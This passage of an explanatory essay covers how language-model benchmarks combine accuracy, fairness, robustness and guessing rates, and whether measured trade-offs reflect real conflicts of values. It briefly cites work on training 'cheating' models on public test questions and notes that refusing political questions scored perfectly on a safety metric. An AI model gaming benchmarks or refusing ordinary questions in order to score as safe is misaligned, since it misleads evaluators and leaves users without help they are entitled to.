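Publishers can also measure several qualities and rank models on each one separately. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known example, Stanford's HELM. The team tried to measure seven qualities in each of 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions, summarizing news and detecting toxic comments. The qualities were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team managed to measure 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and quality.

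Much of HELM's value came from testing 30 models under the same conditions. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%.

In HELM, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did best on all three. Someone who cared only about those three averages would not have had to trade one against another. But the correlation came partly from how HELM defined the scores. Robustness was accuracy after changes such as typing errors, and fairness was accuracy after changes such as rewriting text in another dialect. For both, HELM counted the worst result among several versions of a text. A model that fails on the original text will usually fail on an altered version too.

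The exceptions were substantial. On questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia ranked third in accuracy at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text contained such changes. In some scenarios the most accurate model was neither the fairest nor the most robust. Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on a test of choosing how a passage continues, but better calibrated on a test of science questions.

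These results describe models from 2022. *VHELM* (2024) has since extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text, and HELM Lite is a cheaper version of the original with ten scenarios. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes training "cheating" models on HELM Lite's test questions, which anyone can download. The general index from Artificial Analysis covers much harder work than HELM did, including long business projects and scientific programming, but none of its nine tests compares performance across groups of people or measures the effect of misspellings.

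### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt asked whether a benchmark can cover many different things and still give a stable ranking. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the tasks and the average total. If the models rank in the same order on every task, diversity is 0. For the three filters, each set of ranks adds up to 6, so S is 0 and diversity is 1, the maximum.

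To test stability, they made changes that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. If a share α of the labels remains, a model's expected score s becomes

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that random labels would give. Every model's score changes by the same formula, so the order within the task stays the same. But the gaps between models shrink, and the task then has less influence on the average.

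Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would disturb the overall ranking most. On SuperGLUE, which has eight similar language tasks and a diversity of 0.13, the most disruptive noise reversed the order of 12% of all pairs of models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics and have a diversity of 0.82, it reversed 54%. Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96.

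For benchmarks that use win rates, the researchers added weaker models and tracked the order of the top fifth. The correlation for these benchmarks was 0.61, but this figure is less certain because they had to estimate missing scores.

The noise in these tests could replace up to about 99% of a task's labels, which almost removes the task. When at least half the labels had to stay, the worst case on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed 13% of pairs. The evidence also comes from existing benchmarks, so it doesn't rule out designing one that is both diverse and stable.

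Still, the explanation is simple and probably general. Adding noise to a task has the same effect on an average as lowering its weight. The weights decide the overall order when tasks rank models differently, and hardly matter otherwise. A very stable leaderboard may therefore be stable only because its tasks all measure the same thing. Combining accuracy, fairness and robustness is useful only if the metrics can rank models differently, since otherwise accuracy alone would be enough. The overall ranking will then depend heavily on the weights.

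### Guessing on a general index

A general index can also give a quality so little weight that the overall rank is almost no guide to it. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index. The firm also gives models 3,000 factual questions and records how often they answer wrongly instead of declining. In September, the firm had reported that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

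The index currently gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%. The 41-point difference in not guessing between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is therefore worth only about 2 points on the index. If a medical publisher gave not guessing a weight of 25%, it would be worth about 10.

The record is mixed on whether models rise in the ranking by guessing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the lead with a guessing rate 38 points lower than its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GPT-6 Astra's lower rate also came without any loss of accuracy. In an earlier comparison by Artificial Analysis, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, while Grok 4.20 guessed least. Developers can evidently improve accuracy and reduce guessing at the same time, but buyers can't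 assume that a given model has improved on both.

The guessing rate can mislead too, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, while another answers 20% correctly and guesses on 30% of the rest. The first has the higher guessing rate but gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 24 for the second. Artificial Analysis also publishes a score in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining to answer carries no penalty. This is another combined score with its own weighting, and someone looking up drug doses might think that one wrong answer outweighs a hundred right ones.

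### One ranking or a table that users weight

A single published ranking is quick to read and gives researchers a common target. It is also harder to exploit in advertising than a ranking with adjustable weights. If they could choose the weights, the makers of X, Y and Z could each publish an accurate chart that ranks their own filter first.

Different users have good reasons to want different models, so any published set of weights will be wrong for many of them. A table lets them choose their own weights. It also shows a collapse like the one HELM found on stories, which an average can hide. But many users don't know what weights they would choose, and when given a table with seven columns and 30 models, they may go back to using whichever column comes first.

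Publishers could help by reporting how far the weights can move before the winner changes. Suppose the owner gives overall accuracy a weight of w and splits the rest equally between the worst group and misspelled posts. Then

score of Y − score of Z = 5.9w − 2.5

score of X − score of Y = 5.4w − 5

Z scores best when w, the weight on accuracy, is below about 42%, Y when it is between 42% and 93%, and X only when it is above 93%. An owner doesn't need to know whether accuracy deserves 55% or 70% of the weight, because Y is the best choice either way. X is the most accurate, but an owner would need unusual priorities for it to be the right choice.

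This seems better than either a single ranking or a bare table, though the owner still sets the weights, and the people whose posts the filter removes have no say. A publisher could protect them by listing only filters that reach a minimum for the worst-served group and letting owners weight the other goals. With a minimum of 80%, X would drop off the list, and an owner who cared only about overall accuracy would install Y instead and get four more posts wrong per thousand.

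## Does a measured trade-off show a conflict of values?

A website owner who weighs overall accuracy against worst-group accuracy assumes that both numbers stand for something people care about. If they do, a trade-off between the numbers seems to require a choice between the values behind them. Researchers, lawyers and philosophers often infer from a conflict between two metrics that society must decide which of the two corresponding values matters more.

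### The case for taking trade-offs at face value

Suppose a team has trained every toxicity filter its budget allows, and the most accurate one isn't the fairest. Whichever filter the team installs, it gives up some accuracy or some fairness, whether or not anyone has measured the trade-off. Measuring it lets other people see and dispute the team's choice. The trade-off is much harder to measure with a human moderator, who can't judge the same posts again with slightly different priorities and no memory of the first time.

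Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made this argument about American discrimination law in 2018. A company whose hiring policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage can defend the policy by showing that the business needs it and that no alternative would serve as well. Kleinberg and colleagues think algorithms make such claims easier to check, because they let people "precisely quantify" how much of one goal a company would lose by pursuing another. For this to work, they say, outsiders must be able to examine what the algorithm predicts, what information it uses and what goal it is trained to pursue.

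Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, catalogue ten interactions between qualities such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. They worry that developers who don't know about a tension will let one quality override another. But a catalogue can also make a tension look more certain than it is. The three researchers write that making a model fairer "never improves accuracy" under any definition of fairness, but one of their own definitions equates fairness with the highest overall accuracy, so under that definition the two can't conflict. In the *ABCFair* tests, fairer models were more accurate when researchers scored them against unbiased labels.

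### Whether the metric captures the value

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that a conflict between metrics does not imply a conflict between the values behind them. He rejects a division of labor in which philosophers and the public decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and engineers then pick the matching model. This division works only if the metrics measure the right things.

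A measured trade-off often doesn't show a conflict of values, because institutions train models on a substitute for something they care about but can't observe. American health programs wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used models that predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients who were just as sick. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A fairness rule that selected more of them would create a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy in predicting costs, but it could make the model better at finding sick people.

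Language technology has the same problem. Suppose a school trains a program to grade essays by imitating teachers' marks. The school wants to reward good arguments, but the teachers also take off points for the grammar of students writing in a second language. If the school makes the program treat both groups of students alike, it will agree less with the teachers. The school needs better marks to train on, and debating how much accuracy to sacrifice won't provide them. Fazelpour would treat the trade-off as a sign that something may be wrong with the labels.

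Interpretability raises a different difficulty because people mostly want it for the sake of something else, such as trust or safety. Fazelpour cites a study in which some people lost trust in predictions when they learned that a simple decision tree had made them. A hospital that accepts a less accurate model to gain its doctors' trust could therefore lose both accuracy and trust.

### The model and the people who use it

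A model's accuracy can also differ from the accuracy of the service it belongs to. Suppose a fact-checking organization can use either of two programs to help its staff. Program A misjudges 80 of 1,000 claims and program B misjudges 100. But A's mistakes are subtle, and a human checker catches only 10 of them, while B's are mostly obvious and the checker catches 60. The organization therefore publishes 70 wrong verdicts if it uses A and 40 if it uses B.

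Fazelpour draws on research about human groups, which finds that a group's performance depends only weakly on how good its members are individually, and more on whether they have the same weaknesses. A team might therefore give up some of a model's accuracy to make it easier to understand, and get more accurate decisions from the people who use it.

Fairness can change in the same way when people and software work together. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in standard English and 10% in a dialect, and a moderator reviews every flag. The moderator, who doesn't speak the dialect, clears 80% of the wrongly flagged posts in standard English but only 40% of those in the dialect. The site therefore removes 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 6% in the dialect. A filter that wrongly flagged 9% in standard English and 3% in the dialect would look unfair by itself, but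 with the same moderator the site would remove 1.8% of each.

These numbers are invented, and real ones could support the opposite conclusion. Fazelpour notes that some kinds of explanation lead experts to rely on a model more and check it less, which can make their decisions worse. Tests of the model alone can therefore understate a conflict as well as overstate it.

### Effects that appear over time

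Tests usually measure a model once, but the people who work with it learn from experience. Suppose a filter is right about 99% of short posts and 80% of long ones. Moderators have noticed this, so they accept its verdicts on short posts and check every long one, correcting its mistakes. The site then installs an update that is right about 95% of short posts and 90% of long ones, and the moderators keep their old habits. For 500 posts of each kind:

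| Filter | Accuracy of the filter | Mistakes left after moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 89.5% | 5 |
| Update | 92.5% | 25 |
| Update that keeps its record on short posts (99% and 83%) | 91.0% | 5 |

The more accurate update leaves five times as many mistakes on the site. Fazelpour describes research on updates that give up some accuracy to stay consistent with what users have learned to expect. A model updated this way is more interpretable in the sense that people can predict when it will be right.

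The fairer choice doesn't always look better in the long run. If a bank equalizes approval rates by lending to people who can't repay, their defaults will damage their credit and may widen the gap between groups.

Fazelpour doesn't claim that values never conflict, and his approach reveals some conflicts that model scores don't show. Giving affected people a say in how a system works can slow decisions down. Asking for precise definitions can also cause conflict. A moderation team may be able to work together because its members agree to remove "hateful" posts without having agreed on what the word means. If an engineer asks for an exact definition, the team may have an argument that it had sensibly avoided.

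### How to test a metric

Jacobs and Wallach offer a more systematic way to find out whether a number measures what it should. They begin with the height of a person, where each reading is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But errors can depend on the group. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men exaggerated their height more often than women, and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would still overstate the difference between the sexes. The same applies to fairness scores:

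measured gap = true gap + (average error for group A − average error for group B)

A larger test set reduces random error but not the difference in brackets.

A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. One experienced New York teacher got an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Bui and von der Wense found that fairness gaps in language classifiers typically varied by one to three points between training runs, so a two-point trade-off may disappear when someone repeats the experiment. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that if a bias measure is unreliable, researchers may be able to keep the theory behind it and find better test items, but if it isn't valid, it may turn out to be a good measure of some other bias.

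Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. The last column imagines how a fairness score for a toxicity filter could fail on each.

| Aspect | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A filter that removes nearly every dialect post gets a perfect score |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover what it should, and nothing else? | It counts removed posts but not posts that the site hides from readers |
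| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | It ranks filters in the opposite order from a careful human review |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something unrelated? | It mostly reflects how long the posts are |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | It has no relation to how many appeals dialect speakers win |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people have good reason to believe? | It doesn't improve when the site corrects biased labels |
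| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Developers raise it by ignoring abuse aimed at dialect speakers |

A metric's validity is a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to a newer method, in which researchers use language models to judge other models' output. If the judge favors long answers, that bias may produce an apparent trade-off between brevity and quality.

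### What researchers mean by "bias"

Before testing whether a metric is valid, researchers have to know what it is supposed to measure. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP and found that many didn't explain this. 16% gave only a vague reason for the work or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias just as something that hurts performance.

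Researchers also used the term "racial bias" for very different things. It described a model that placed African American names close to unpleasant words, a program that gave sentences different emotional scores when a name changed, and a filter that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first two cases concern how software treats text about people, while the third concerns how it treats the people who write the text.

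The papers' methods often didn't match the reasons they gave for the work. Thirty of the papers mentioned harms in which a system denies people resources or opportunities, such as jobs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce such harms. Many researchers measured stereotypes inside a model and assumed that these would eventually affect tasks such as sorting job applications. Cabello and colleagues later found no correlation between measures of these stereotypes and measures of such effects in the models they tested.

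When a paper from this period reports that reducing bias lowered accuracy by two points, readers can't conclude that society must choose between accuracy and racial equality. They first need to know who would have been better off. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to say which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The survey ended in May 2020, so its percentages may not describe current research, but these questions apply to any new bias metric.

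### Someone still has to choose a model

A website owner may agree with all of this and still need to install a filter soon. Nobody can measure how every available filter will interact with every moderator over the next five years. An owner who refuses to rely on doubtful metrics will choose by price or reputation instead, which are probably worse guides to fairness.

The owner can often avoid choosing between accuracy and fairness by paying dialect speakers to relabel the data, or by hiring moderators who know the dialect. The owner must then choose between fairness and money. This is progress, because the owner can no longer claim that accuracy made the unfairness unavoidable, but it is still a choice between things the owner values.

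Fazelpour allows that it can be reasonable to judge decisions by the model's properties alone. The case for this is strongest when a filter deletes posts without human review, people from every group have checked the labels, and the site changes slowly. Otherwise, the site's owner can use the model's scores for now and record removals and successful appeals, which will show within months whether the scores were misleading.

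### Keeping metrics that contradict one another

Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that researchers should keep both metrics when two conflict, whereas most try to remove the conflict or choose one. Their argument covers rival measures of one idea, such as the fairness formulas that no imperfect model can satisfy together when base rates differ, and measures of different ideas, such as accuracy and privacy.

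One of Dai and Xiao's arguments is that each metric represents a moral view that some people hold, so dropping it would leave those people out. But computer scientists wrote most of the formulas, and Dai and Xiao don't show that any particular community holds the view behind a given one. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures favored equity and people from collectivist cultures favored equality and need. Such general preferences are weak evidence of a preference for equal false positive rates. Dai and Xiao also concede that the variety of metrics, rather than the contradictions between them, helps to represent different people, and that they would be happy if the metrics agreed. They claim only that a varied set will almost always contain some contradictions, which is plausible.

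They also argue that several metrics capture more of a concept than one does. They borrow from Wittgenstein, who observed that no single feature is common to all the things we call games. Fairness and political neutrality may be like this. Dai and Xiao describe tests of nine language models on 7,314 political questions, in which refusing to answer scored 100% for safety and poorly for usefulness. Someone who saw only the safety score might conclude that refusing is the best answer. But the argument works only for metrics that measure some part of the concept. A bias score with no connection to how anyone is treated adds no useful information, even if it disagrees with the other scores.

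The third reason is practical. Dai and Xiao say that training a model on conflicting goals stops it from exploiting the quirks of any one measure, so it works better on new data. Their evidence is poor. They point to PCGrad, a training method that improved results on an image task, but PCGrad is designed to reduce conflict between goals during training. If anything, its success suggests that the conflict was harmful. They also attribute an improvement in sentiment classification to the paper in which Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, but that paper's experiment is about credit scores. The ConflictGuide experiments better support a weaker claim, since automated searches found more accurate models when the agent could see measurements of two competing behaviors, though it didn't have to treat them as equal goals.

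Dai and Xiao's practical advice is better than their third argument. They want regulators to set a tolerance for each metric rather than demand perfection, and they cite work by Bell and colleagues on 18 datasets that found many models close to satisfying incompatible fairness formulas at once. A tolerance can make an impossible demand achievable, but somebody has to set it. A filter that wrongly removes 2.2% of one group's harmless posts and 8.6% of another's passes with a tolerance of seven percentage points and fails with five. Dai and Xiao also propose that every metric come with a document explaining what it measures and whose values it reflects or omits, which would answer much of Blodgett and colleagues' complaint.

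### Reasonable people with different weights

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists face a similar problem when they choose between theories, and *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) summarizes his account. Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists who agree on the list can still disagree about a theory, because they may interpret a quality differently or give the qualities different weights. Simplicity, for example, can be interpreted in two ways when comparing Copernicus's astronomy with Ptolemy's, since Copernicus used more economical mathematics but needed just as much calculation to predict a planet's position. Kuhn concluded that two scientists with the same evidence can rationally prefer different theories.

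If he was right, a researcher who prefers filter Y in the invented example and one who prefers Z may both be reasonable. They would still have to agree on some things, such as rejecting a filter that is worse in every respect.

Kuhn believed that there are many acceptable rules for combining the qualities and no way to single out one of them. Okasha noticed that if each quality is like a voter who ranks the theories, and if Arrow's conditions are reasonable for science, then Arrow's theorem implies that no acceptable rule exists. To avoid this result, he follows the economist Amartya Sen in using more information than rankings. Okasha (2015) explains in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, a reply to critics, that the qualities don't need a common unit. It can be enough for each to have a scale with a true zero, so that people can compare percentage changes.

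Accuracies and error rates both have such scales. One rule that uses these scales is to multiply each filter's three accuracies (overall, on the worst group and on misspelled posts) and choose the filter with the highest product. Another is to multiply each filter's three error rates and choose the filter with the lowest product.

| Filter | Product of accuracies | Product of error rates |
|---|---|---|
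| X | 0.505 | 0.0059 |
| Y | 0.564 | 0.0031 |
| Z | 0.586 | 0.0041 |

The first rule selects Z and the second selects Y. Both rules avoid Arrow's problem, and neither is obviously better. The extra information is enough to show that acceptable rules exist, but, as Kuhn said, there are still too many of them.

Interpretability is harder to include, because people can often say which of two models is easier to understand but not by what percentage. Okasha agrees with one critic, Jacob Stegenga, that Sen's solution isn't always available. Another critic, Michael Morreau, thinks Arrow's theorem was never a threat, because it assumes that each voter could have ranked the options in any order, and a simple theory could not have been a complicated one. The length of a filter's word list is likewise fixed, but the filter's accuracy depends on the posts used to test it.

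### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments even when they accept a single claim. Evidence never makes a claim completely certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want stronger evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

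A toxicity filter shows how it works. Let p be the probability that a post is toxic, M the harm of leaving a toxic post online and W the harm of removing a harmless one. Removing the post does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, that is, when p > W / (W + M)

If removing a harmless post is as bad as leaving up a toxic one, the filter should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be toxic. If wrongful removal is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. Even a 50% threshold therefore depends on a value judgment about the two mistakes.

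Suppose a researcher reports that filter Y is fair after it classified 91% of 800 standard English posts and 89% of 200 dialect posts correctly. With samples this small, the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in the dialect's favor to about 7 points against it. Whether that evidence is enough to call Y fair depends on what would happen to the dialect's speakers if the researcher were wrong.

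Defenders of value-free science accept that values influence which questions scientists study and which experiments are ethical, but they want to keep values out of judgments about what the evidence shows. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. On this view, the researcher should publish the gap with its margin of error and let the website's owner decide what counts as fair.

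This is good advice, but it doesn't remove values from the research. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the evidence supports that figure. In 2000 Heather Douglas added that scientists make risky choices long before they have a result to report. In the experiments she discussed on the poison dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were tumors. NLP researchers depend on annotators in the same way. If researchers instruct annotators to mark doubtful posts as toxic, every score already reflects a view about which mistake is worse. Researchers can publish those instructions so readers who disagree can relabel the doubtful posts and see what changes.

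### Values in the turn to deep learning

Dotan and Milli (2019) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that values also shaped the field's choice of methods. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points lower than the runner-up's. Researchers then turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The usual explanation is that deep learning was the better method.

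Dotan and Milli point out that neural networks had won four other image contests in the preceding 16 months, with much less effect. ImageNet was unusual partly because of its size. The 2010 contest used about 1.46 million images, while its main predecessor used fewer than 20,000. Deep learning does best with a lot of data and computing power, and other methods often do better with little. Researchers who treated ImageNet as the decisive test also accepted that models should compete with plenty of both, which suited deep learning. The computing power used for the leading results doubled about every two years until 2012, and about every three and a half months after that.

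These conditions have social consequences. Expensive hardware gives rich companies an advantage, training uses a lot of energy, and large datasets often contain personal information. Dotan and Milli don't think accuracy is neutral even apart from these consequences. American law forbids lenders to turn people down for being single, even if the data show that single people are less likely to repay. For reasons of fairness, the law therefore restricts which accurate predictions a lender may use.

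They listed logical reasoning among the areas where deep learning did less well, and doubted that success with photographs justified so much hope. Deep networks now prove difficult theorems, so the hope was largely justified, and it is less likely that deep learning owed its rise mainly to tests that favored it. But this doesn't answer their question about standards. Even if a method wins when data and computing power are unlimited, people can reasonably ask how much computation its accuracy required. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI proposed that researchers report accuracy relative to the computation used, not accuracy alone.

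### Facts, measures and priorities

When people argue about whether to give up accuracy for fairness, they may disagree about the facts. One person may think no filter can reach 95% on standard English and 89% on the dialect, while another thinks one can. They may also disagree about whether moderators will catch a filter's mistakes. Training a filter that reaches those scores would settle the first question, although failing to train one would not. To help answer the second, the site can run each filter with real moderators for a month.

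Settling disagreements about measures takes both evidence and argument. If someone says that the labels misrepresent the dialect, its speakers can relabel a sample, and the site can check whether the new labels better predict which removals it later reverses. But relabeling can't settle a disagreement between people who mean different things by "fair". Someone who wants equal error rates and someone who wants a flag to mean the same thing in every group can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether the system is fair. Jacobs and Wallach would have them argue openly about which kind of equality matters here.

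That is a disagreement about priorities, as is the question of how many harmless posts a site may remove to get rid of one abusive post. No experiment can settle such a disagreement. People can still give reasons, for example by showing that someone's position has consequences that person wouldn't accept, or that the person weighs the same harm differently when it happens to their own group. The law sometimes sets a limit. When reasons don't settle the matter, people need a procedure, such as a vote or a negotiation, and it matters who takes part. Dotan and Milli cite the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks that laypeople should have a say in which problems scientists work on, and ask whether they should also have a say in the standards of machine learning.

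It isn't always clear whether people who prefer different filters disagree about metrics or about values. One way to tell is to show everyone the same list of posts each filter would remove, without the scores, along with what is known about the writers and readers. If they then agree on a filter, they were arguing about the metrics. Their values conflict if they still want different filters despite agreeing about how each removal would affect people.
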